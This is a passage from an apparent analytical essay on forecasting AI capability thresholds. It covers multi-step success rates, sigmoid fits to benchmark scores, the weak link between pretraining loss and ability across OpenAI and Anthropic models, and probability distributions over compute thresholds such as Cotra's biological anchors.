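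Very low success rates can be measured in some cases, given enough attempts. A model with a $q = 0.90$ chance of completing each step finishes about one 50-step task in 200, so a test with 100 tasks has a 60% chance of recording no successes. At $q = 0.80$ it finishes about one in 70,000. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such low rates by letting small models try each problem up to 100,000 times until an answer passed. Using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems, and it solved 5.990%.

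That is very close, but 2.4 billion is only 1.6 times 1.5 billion, and another of their predictions was off by 19%. On five of eight tasks that required picking up an unusual pattern from examples, success accelerated faster than their scaling law allows. The multi-step formula can't account for those five, because they also proved that a chain of steps, each following the law at its own pace, would slow down as the hardest step eventually limits the whole chain. They guess that a better internal method takes over as models grow, but describe their test of this as superficial.

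Brute force also requires that success can be checked automatically and that failure is harmless, which rules it out for much of what people worry about. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) instead took models that still scored at chance and trained them further on examples of the task. With more examples, weaker models began to succeed, and the researchers used this pattern to estimate when models would succeed with only a prompt. The method worked on all four benchmarks they tried, but only 1.9 to 4.3 times ahead in compute. At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, that gives three to seven months of warning. For tasks at which models have already begun to succeed, OpenAI has predicted results 1,000 times ahead, which would be almost three years at the same rate.

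Knowing which level matters is a separate problem that better measurement doesn't solve. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers using the same model. One checks its work every few hours and wants fewer errors in each stretch, while the other wants it to run unattended for as long as possible. They could agree on $q$ to three decimal places and still disagree about whether the model is good enough.

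Even for one user with one 50-step task, the date depends on how much failure the user can tolerate. A 50% success rate requires a per-step reliability of 0.986, and a 90% success rate requires 0.998. If loss follows the power law above, going from 50% to 90% takes about 200,000 times more compute, or five years at the faster growth rate. A model that catches its own mistakes would get there sooner, but the user would still have to choose between the two success rates before anyone could give a date.

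## Fitting S-curves to benchmark scores

Forecasters can estimate the link between compute and success by fitting an S-shaped curve to existing models' benchmark scores and extending it, without deriving the link from first principles. This is the first main reply to the objection. It replaces the unknown function in premise 3 with a measured one, at least for abilities that have a benchmark. How well this works depends mostly on how much of the curve the existing scores cover.

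### The method

The forecaster first chooses an input $x$, which can be the logarithm of training compute, a model's release date, or a general capability score based on other benchmarks. The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the scores:

$$s(x) = F + \frac{A - F}{1 + e^{-k(x - x_0)}}$$

Here $F$ is the floor, $A$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the steepness, and $x_0$ is the midpoint, where the score is halfway between floor and ceiling. On a test with four answer options the floor is 25%, because guessing earns that much. To find when models will reach some score $s^*$, the forecaster solves for the input:

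$$x^* = x_0 + \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{s^* - F}{A - s^*}$$

If $x$ is the release date, $x^*$ is already the forecast. If $x$ is compute or capability, the forecaster also needs a trend in that input to turn $x^*$ into a date.

The ceiling strongly affects how much compute models need to reach a high score. On a four-option test with its midpoint at 10^25 FLOP and a steepness of 2 per order of magnitude, models reach 90% at about 10^25.9 FLOP if the ceiling is 100%. If mistakes in the answer key cap the score at 92%, they need 10^26.7 FLOP, which takes just over a year longer when compute grows fivefold a year, and if the cap is 89%, they never reach 90%.

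### Fits against compute

OpenAI made the best-known prediction of this kind before it finished training GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. The formula it used for the predictions was in effect the Gompertz curve from the last section, with the ceiling fixed at 100%. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

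This forecast was registered in advance and spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute. But very low pass rates are hard or impossible to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It made no prediction for the 15 hardest problems, on which GPT-4 was most likely to do something that smaller models couldn't.

A factor of 1,000 in compute may also be further than forecasters can usually extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a backtest on Pythia, a family of open research models, that used results from smaller models to predict the success rate of the largest. The forecasts were useful when they included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable. For a developer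 that keeps building models the same way, two orders of magnitude is just under three years of compute growth at the current pace.

David Owen's 2024 paper *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* pooled public models from different developers and related their BIG-Bench results to compute. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict average performance across the tasks but not performance on individual tasks. Averaging helps because scores on different tasks start to rise at different amounts of compute, so the average can rise gradually even if each task's score rises steeply. Unfortunately, most threshold events resemble a single task more than an average of 200 tasks.

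Multiple-choice scores are even harder to forecast, because a forecaster also needs a trend for the wrong answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues found. Shifts among the wrong answers don't cancel out over thousands of questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only if one of them is close to beating the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong answer to every question, but they leave open whether anyone could extrapolate those trends accurately.

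Sigmoids can also describe reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how many held-out mathematics problems a model solved as its training went on. They fitted

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is the success rate at the start and $C$ is the computing time. This is the same logistic curve as before, with $\ln C$ as the input and $B$ as the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run (hours of work by a single AI chip) closely matched the next 50,000. Three repeated runs put the margin of error on the ceiling at about two percentage points.

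The ceiling depends on the training recipe, though. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer with higher numerical precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A forecaster relying on the original fit would have wrongly concluded that the model could never reach 55%. A doubling of compute is also a short extrapolation, since OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3.

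### Fits against a general capability score

Compute is hard to use for comparing developers, because some achieve much better performance with the same number of FLOP. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used standard benchmark results instead. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families and looked for a few underlying quantities that would explain the differences. One quantity explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%. Within each family, the main quantity rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

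Ruan and colleagues then fitted sigmoids from these quantities to harder tasks. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. They also predicted some of the disputed emergent abilities from small models. This is good evidence that different abilities improve together in a regular way. But as Pimpale and colleagues point out, the method needs benchmark results from a new model family before it can predict that family's performance. It can estimate how an existing model will do on a test that hasn't been run on it yet, but it can't predict when models will reach a capability threshold without a separate forecast of the capability scores.

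Epoch AI's capability index supplies such a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which gives every model an ability $\theta$ and every benchmark a difficulty $\delta$ on one scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, and $a$ determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, and the best models have improved by about 0.55 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 3.2, models should reach 50% on it about a year after GPT-5, or between ten and fifteen months after if the rate is the only uncertainty. This is the same division as in the first section, but with a measured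 threshold.

Ho and colleagues checked what the method would have predicted in September 2024, a date they chose as close to the worst case. It would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, because reasoning models were just arriving. The estimates of $\delta$ are a bigger problem for dating thresholds. For the newest and hardest benchmarks, most of the data come from models that score close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the benchmarks look harder than they are. The forecast dates for those benchmarks would then be too late.

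### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the scores of the best available models. Each method started from either training compute or release date and predicted the benchmark score directly or through an intermediate measure. The intermediate measure was either the main capability quantity from Ruan and colleagues or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They fitted each method to older models and tested how well it predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks in all. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points.

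| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Capability quantity | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute when the forecast used an intermediate measure, probably because newer models benefit from better algorithms as well as more compute. These errors are for short forecasts, and some of the test periods lasted only two months.

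In February 2025 the team used release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings to forecast results on agent benchmarks for January 2026. For SWE-bench Verified they predicted 87% for models with the best available supporting software and 54% for models with a simple set of tools. On Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, the two predictions were 66% and 55%. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in January 2026, had scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified. The 87% forecast was therefore about six points too high, which is within the method's usual error. On the fitted curve, models should have reached 81% about three months earlier.

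The choice of supporting software affected the dates far more. With the best software, the forecast for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With simple tools, it was January 2028. Both forecasts use the same problems and the same trend in ratings, so a date for this score doesn't mean much unless the forecaster specifies which software the model uses.

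### Before the curve bends

Most of these successes involve benchmarks on which models were already making progress. Extrapolation is much harder while scores are still near the floor. To see why, set the floor to zero. Far below the midpoint, $e^{-k(x - x_0)}$ is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters:

$$s(x) \approx A\,e^{k(x - x_0)} = \left(A\,e^{-k x_0}\right)e^{kx}$$

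The early data determine $k$ and the product $Ae^{-kx_0}$, but not the ceiling $A$ and the midpoint $x_0$ separately. A forecaster can triple $A$, raise $x_0$ by $\ln 3 / k$, and fit the early scores almost as well.

Suppose two S-curves both have a steepness of 2 per order of magnitude. One has a ceiling of 30% and a midpoint at 10^26 FLOP, and the other has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint at about 10^26.55 FLOP.

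| Training compute (FLOP) | Score with a 30% ceiling | Score with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 10^24 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10^25 | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 10^26 | 15% | 23% |
| 10^27 | 26% | 64% |
| 10^28 | 29% | 85% |

At 10^25 FLOP, the two curves differ by one or two questions on a 500-question test, which is well within the noise. Yet models on the higher curve will reach 50% in about 2.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year, and models on the lower curve will never reach it.

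For most benchmarks the forecaster can fix the ceiling near 100%, as OpenAI did, which removes much of the ambiguity. The steepness is still uncertain when the only data are a few low scores. Suppose models score 1% at 10^24 FLOP and the ceiling is 100%. With a steepness of 2.5, they will reach 50% after another 1.8 orders of magnitude of compute, and with a steepness of 1.5, after another 3.1. If compute grows fivefold a year, the two dates are about 21 months apart.

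Using the highest score in the data as the ceiling is worse. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) fitted a sigmoid linking loss to scores on the MMLU exam questions, with a ceiling of 80% because no model in their data had scored higher. They were studying the gap between large and small developers, and they acknowledged that a higher ceiling would change its size. Anyone who used their curve to date a score of 85% would have concluded that no model could reach it, although GPT-4 had scored 86.4% two years before they published.

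The same problem occurs outside AI. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) reports logistic fits to the number of homes with solar panels, repeated with more and more of the latest months removed. The estimates of where adoption would level off became stable only when the data extended past the peak in new installations, which is the curve's midpoint, where about half of the eventual adopters already have panels.

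### Sigmoids in time

The curves above level off because the test scores have a maximum. Models can keep improving after they answer every question correctly, so the plateau shows only that the benchmark can no longer measure their improvement. A sigmoid in compute or capability is therefore compatible with steady or even accelerating progress. Fitting a sigmoid in time to a measure that has no maximum is a much stronger claim, because it implies a limit on progress itself. The forecaster also doesn't know what ceiling to put in the formula.

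*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models released between February 2019 and November 2025. METR had found that these time horizons were growing exponentially. The logistic curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

A logistic curve that starts from zero reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which in the Wharton preprint's fit falls two months before the release of GPT-5. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a curve that passes close to it levels off at about four and a half hours or less. The preprint is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours according to a forecaster's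 essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had already published a figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but that model wasn't among the 15 used in the fit.

The fitting method helps explain the early midpoint. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR used its logarithm. With their method, a 10% miss on a two-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as a 10% miss on a two-minute one. The last few models therefore dominated the fit, and their horizons had been rising in a roughly straight line. A logistic curve is steepest and straightest in the middle, so the fit placed those models there. The logistic curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because the two methods minimize different quantities.

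They also built a second model, which multiplies one sigmoid for the abilities of base models by another for reasoning. The base sigmoid has its midpoint in November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Its forecast was also too low for Claude Opus 4.6, because it stayed close to METR's long-run trend, which reached somewhat under 20 hours only at the end of 2026. More importantly, the plateau is built into the model. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered sigmoids keeps growing until the last of them passes its midpoint, so the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will arrive, a question they leave to others.

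The Wharton team said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they also considered continued exponential growth plausible. That more modest claim is reasonable. METR rejects the logistic curve partly because fitting only its left side gives "wildly different asymptotes", but data too early to locate a ceiling can't rule one out either. The team was wrong, however, to treat the midpoint of their fit as evidence about when growth would slow.

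The Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the Wharton fit to official forecasts that kept predicting that the growth of solar power and the fall in birth rates would soon slow. It recommends studying whatever drives a trend, such as the money and chips available for new data centres. For people who can't do that, it suggests expecting the trend to last about as long again as it has so far. Under this rule, a seven-year-old trend has a probability of $t/(7+t)$ of ending within $t$ years, or 22% for two years. The rule is crude, and the answer depends on when one thinks the trend began, but it gives a probability for a plateau, which a logistic fit to early data can't do reliably.

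### From a score to an event

When models are already well up the curve and the ceiling is known, a sigmoid fit can date a benchmark score to within months. This refutes premise 3 for the score itself. Dating an event also requires a function from the score to the event, which the fit does not provide. Maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified, so the gap between score and event can be large even when the benchmark consists of real work.

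Some benchmarks come closer to measuring a threshold that matters. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research tasks, each designed to take a human expert about eight hours, and a score of 1 means that a model has matched the experts. Using results from only eight models, Pimpale and colleagues estimated that models would reach that score in December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. A company deciding when to hand research work to a model would also need to know whether a score of 1 is enough, or whether it should wait for 1.3 because its own projects are messier than the benchmark's.

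## Models with the same loss and different abilities

If each important ability appeared at a specific pretraining loss, forecasters could date abilities from the loss curve alone, without relying on benchmarks, whose scores have a ceiling. Outsiders couldn't test this on the best models until OpenAI published its loss figures on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic published its own on 4 December. The figures bear on premise 1, that forecasters can extrapolate loss some years ahead, and on premise 3, that nobody knows how loss translates into ability.

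### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Cotra and Denain fitted two line segments to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models. Loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Extending the first line at the end of 2025 would have predicted a loss of about 0.88 by November 2026, and 0.76 only in the early 2030s. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, had reached 0.761 by November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased model, which Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, has a loss of 0.732.

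The scaling law doesn't predict a bend like this. If effective compute grows by a constant factor $G$ each year, the power law $L = A\,C^{-\alpha}$ implies

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\alpha\,(\ln G)\,L$$

so the yearly fall should shrink slowly as the loss itself shrinks. For the loss to fall seven times as fast from nearly the same level, $\ln G$ has to be about seven times as large. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 10.7 times a year, it would now have to grow about 16 million times a year, which is absurd. If it had been growing only 1.5 times a year, 17 times a year would be enough. The bend is therefore much easier to explain if OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled beforehand.

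Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and did not correct for it. If the new method used 5% fewer tokens for the same text, each token would carry more information, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement, and the older slope would be too shallow. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the whole shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

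### Delayed research or faster research

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Five or six months then passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2, which is long enough for another large training run. On this account OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had saved up, and used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out.

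A more alarming possibility is that AI systems are now speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) argued this about Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a few weeks before the loss data came out. METR found that capability progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the year before, and attributed most of the continuing speed-up to AI. The public version of METR's investigation omits the reasons for that attribution, so outsiders can't judge them.

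These explanations imply different forecasts. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the curve should flatten once the backlog is gone. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the curve could stay steep or get steeper.

Anthropic's loss figures help a little in choosing between them. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company tests on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable between companies. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An internal model from November is at 0.225, so the loss has fallen by about 0.043 a year since April, roughly double the earlier rate. This overstates the speed-up because it compares an unreleased model with released ones. The speed-up is smaller if measured to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, which is at 0.237.

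Anthropic's curve has no sevenfold bend, although its researchers have been using AI heavily. This favours gw's explanation for most of what happened at OpenAI, but AI could still have helped somewhat at both companies.

If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the best slope to extrapolate may be the average over the whole period. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, loss fell by 0.05 to 0.06 a year. At that pace, loss would take a little over a year to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, compared with 2.7 years at the old slope and under five months at the new one. Premise 1 is weak here, because even a forecaster who knew that the threshold was 0.70 would have to choose among these three estimates.

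### Equal loss, unequal scores

The table lists models with similar losses next to their scores on two capability indices. Anthropic adapted its index from Epoch AI's and added many internal benchmarks, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. For these older models they agree to within two points. The losses and Anthropic's scores are as 机器之心 reports them, and the last column comes from Epoch AI's public data. (Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

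| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 142 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss, which is about a month of progress at OpenAI's old pace, but by 18 to 22 points in ability. The ability gap is too large to be noise, because Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4o ends at 131 and its interval for o3 starts at 145. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores well below o1 and o3 in ability.

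The range of abilities among models with similar loss gets wider when more models are included. Mowshowitz points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over that time, their score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, but GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher.

Progress in loss and in ability has also sped up at different times. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss started falling much faster in 2026, the index did not speed up by nearly as large a factor, according to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis. Someone forecasting ability from loss alone would have missed the acceleration in 2024 and overestimated the one in 2026.

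### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. After enough rounds on mathematics and programming problems, the model learns useful habits, such as splitting a problem into parts, checking its work and changing approach when one fails. Companies measure the recorded loss on the base model, before this training, so two models built on the same base have the same recorded loss even if their later training differs.

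According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, and later training lets the model access it. The multi-step formula from earlier shows how much later training can improve results. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 22% of 50-step tasks. If reinforcement learning trains it to catch and repair half its mistakes, its effective reliability per step rises to 98.5% and it completes 47%.

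Reasoning models can do this checking in the long chains of thought they write. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, according to OpenAI's post as summarized in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss curve therefore does not show the main change from GPT-4o to o1.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a cleaner case because it published its models and explained how it made them. DeepSeek-R1 uses the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 but has different training on top, mainly reinforcement learning for reasoning. V3 came out in late December 2024 and scores 133 on Epoch AI's index. R1 came out less than four weeks later and scores 140. The best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the change in training was worth nearly six months of progress.

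Reinforcement learning may also explain the speed-up at Anthropic that Cotra attributes to AI-assisted research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist separates the index scores by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. People attributed Anthropic's doubling to coding agents, although nobody had suggested that explanation for OpenAI's. nostalgebraist asks why both doublings shouldn't be the one-time effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic might have adopted later. The scores fit either explanation, since both predict a doubling at Anthropic at about that time.

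### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki knows that reinforcement learning matters, since OpenAI built o1 with it, but he thinks the methods used after pretraining are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can compress it, because text to which the model assigns a high probability takes fewer bits to store. At a loss of 0.904 an average token takes 1.30 bits, and at 0.732 it takes 1.06. Pachocki thinks the pace at which compressors improve is the key to understanding the course of AI progress.

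He also has practical reasons, which 机器之心 lists. Loss summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't saturate the way benchmarks do. It might give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage when a model may start to become risky.

Loss is more informative than training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, often far less. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out in 2025 and scores about 15 points lower than the best Claude models of mid-2026. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes that better algorithms have made total training compute a much poorer guide to ability than loss, though he opposes using loss alone to limit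 development.

There is good evidence for Pachocki's view when models get similar training after pretraining. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the reasoning training of o1, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and the higher score. Anthropic's recent models fit the pattern even better. Seven of them, from Fable 5 in June 2026 to the internal model from November, range from 0.250 to 0.225 in loss and from 170 to 186 on Anthropic's index. A straight line through the seven misses none of them by more than three points. (Some of this agreement is automatic, because both numbers improve with time.)

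But the line doesn't fit older models. It predicts a score of about 155 for the three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279, but their real scores were between 130 and 140.5. Anthropic now gets much more capability from a base model at a given loss than it did in early 2025. The line will presumably move again when training methods next improve, and we can't predict from the loss data when that will be.

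Developers can also change the loss without making the finished model better or worse. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include a different schedule for lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining, extra training objectives, and a mismatch between the formats of the test and training data.

Pachocki's one forecast on the loss scale is that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, overfeed.news reports. The internal model is at 0.732, so OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the 2026 pace, or in about a year and a half at the old pace. Yudkowsky had complained that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki has named a range in advance but not the capabilities, so it would be hard to show that he was wrong.

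### How far a date can move

Suppose a forecaster at the end of February 2025, just after the release of GPT-4.5, wants to predict when OpenAI will reach 147 on Epoch AI's index. The forecaster has OpenAI's loss figures and uses only the two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. From the first to the second, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by about 9 points. Another 9 points or so should need a further fall of 0.030, to about 0.846. At 0.022 a year, that takes 1.4 years, so the forecast is July 2026.

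OpenAI released o3, which scores 147, in April 2025. That was seven weeks after the forecast would have been made and about fifteen months before the date it would have given. A more careful forecaster would have noticed that o1 already scored 143 and distrusted the line. But to do better, they would have had to forecast how quickly reinforcement learning would improve, and the loss series contains no information about that.

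The same problem applies to a threshold for a dangerous capability. A company could cross the threshold within weeks by training a base model it already has with more reinforcement learning. If it were watching only its loss curve, and its next base model were a year away, it could wrongly conclude that it had a year to prepare.

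## Treating the unknown threshold as a probability distribution over compute

A forecaster who can't say where $E^*$ lies may still think that some values are much likelier than others. The second main reply to the objection is therefore to accept premise 3, put a probability distribution over the possible thresholds, and use it to calculate a probability of arrival for each year. A forecaster can do this even for abilities that have no benchmark.

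### From a threshold distribution to a date

Let $F(x)$ be the probability that an event requires no more than $10^x$ FLOP of effective compute. The event has happened by year $t$ if effective compute has passed the threshold by then, so

$$P(\text{arrival by } t) = F(\log_{10} E(t))$$

If effective compute has already reached $E_0$ without the event, the forecaster can rule out every threshold below $E_0$. The probabilities of the remaining thresholds then have to add up to 1 again:

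$$P(\text{arrival by } t \mid \text{none so far}) = \frac{F(\log_{10} E(t)) - F(\log_{10} E_0)}{1 - F(\log_{10} E_0)}$$

As an example, take Epoch AI's 2023 guess for transformative AI, centred on 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and assume that the exponent follows a normal distribution. Suppose effective compute now stands at 10^29 FLOP. (That level is only an illustration. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 physical FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Counting better algorithms since 2023, the largest known training runs come to somewhere near 10^28.)

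The level 10^29 is one standard deviation below the centre, and 16% of a normal distribution lies below that point. If the event hasn't happened by the time compute reaches 10^29, the forecaster can drop that 16%. Another 9.4% of the original distribution lies between 10^29 and 10^30, so the chance of the event in the next factor of ten is 9.4 divided by the remaining 84.1, or 11%.

| Effective compute reaches | Chance of the event by then | Years at 10.7× a year | Years at 3.6× a year |
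|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 11% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10^31 | 25% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 10^32 | 41% | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| 10^33 | 56% | 3.9 | 7.2 |
| 10^35 | 81% | 5.8 | 10.8 |

The chance that the next tenfold increase in compute will cross the threshold rises as compute grows. If effective compute reached 10^32 and the threshold had not been crossed, the chance of crossing it by 10^33 would be 26%.

These numbers depend more on the centre of the distribution than on its width. Halving the standard deviation to 1.5 lowers the probability from 11% to 7%, and doubling it to 6 lowers the probability to 9%. Moving the centre down to 10^30 raises the probability to 21%, while moving it up to 10^35 lowers the probability to less than 3%.

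The lower thresholds are also harder to rule out in practice than in the formula. Epoch AI dates transformative AI by a leap in world output, which would come some time after the training run that made it possible, so a model that finished training last month might turn out to be enough to cause that leap.

### Tasks that no model can do yet

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, that extending measured trends works well for tasks that models can already do at some minimal level, and badly for tasks they can't do. This is a reason to guess at thresholds instead of relying only on measured trends. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI systems could and couldn't do, which did not include question answering, programming or mathematics.

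Erdil mainly criticizes an estimate by economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Roughly, Acemoglu multiplied the share of work exposed to language models (20%), the share of exposed tasks that companies would find worth automating (23%), and the cost saving on those tasks (15%). A task that no model could do in 2024 adds nothing to this product, even if models learn to do it in 2026.

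Erdil starts from the human brain instead, because it shows that certain resources are sufficient. The brain runs on about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 10^24 FLOP over thirty years, which the largest training runs passed around 2023. For most tasks, developers also have as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, so they lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using far less than 10^45 FLOP of search, a ceiling that Erdil takes from thermodynamics.

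Erdil then assumes that the computation needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between what developers have used so far (at most 10^30 FLOP) and 10^45 FLOP. If the total used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for the whole approach being wrong, then argues that the figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training.

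The flat distribution is crude, and lowering its ceiling from 10^45 to 10^36 would raise the probability from 20% to 50%. It is still useful when every model scores zero on a benchmark, because a curve fitted to those scores gives no date.

### Cotra's anchors

The best-known threshold distribution comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy that most people call Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody could measure that, so she used six starting points from biology.

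Three of them assume a neural network somewhat larger than the brain, running at about 10^16 FLOP per second with about 3×10^14 parameters. The compute needed to train it is

$$\text{training FLOP} = f \times H \times K P^{0.8}$$

Here $f$ is the number of operations per second of experience, and $H$ is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether the model did well. The last factor is the number of such stretches the model has to learn from, which grows with its parameter count $P$. Cotra was least sure about $H$. A model that predicts text gets feedback almost immediately, but learning to pick up a new profession might require feedback over months or years. She therefore made three versions, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year.

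The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised it by three orders of magnitude, partly because models need far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about a hundred lifetimes to read. The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming the average ancestor performed about as many operations as a nematode worm.

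| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
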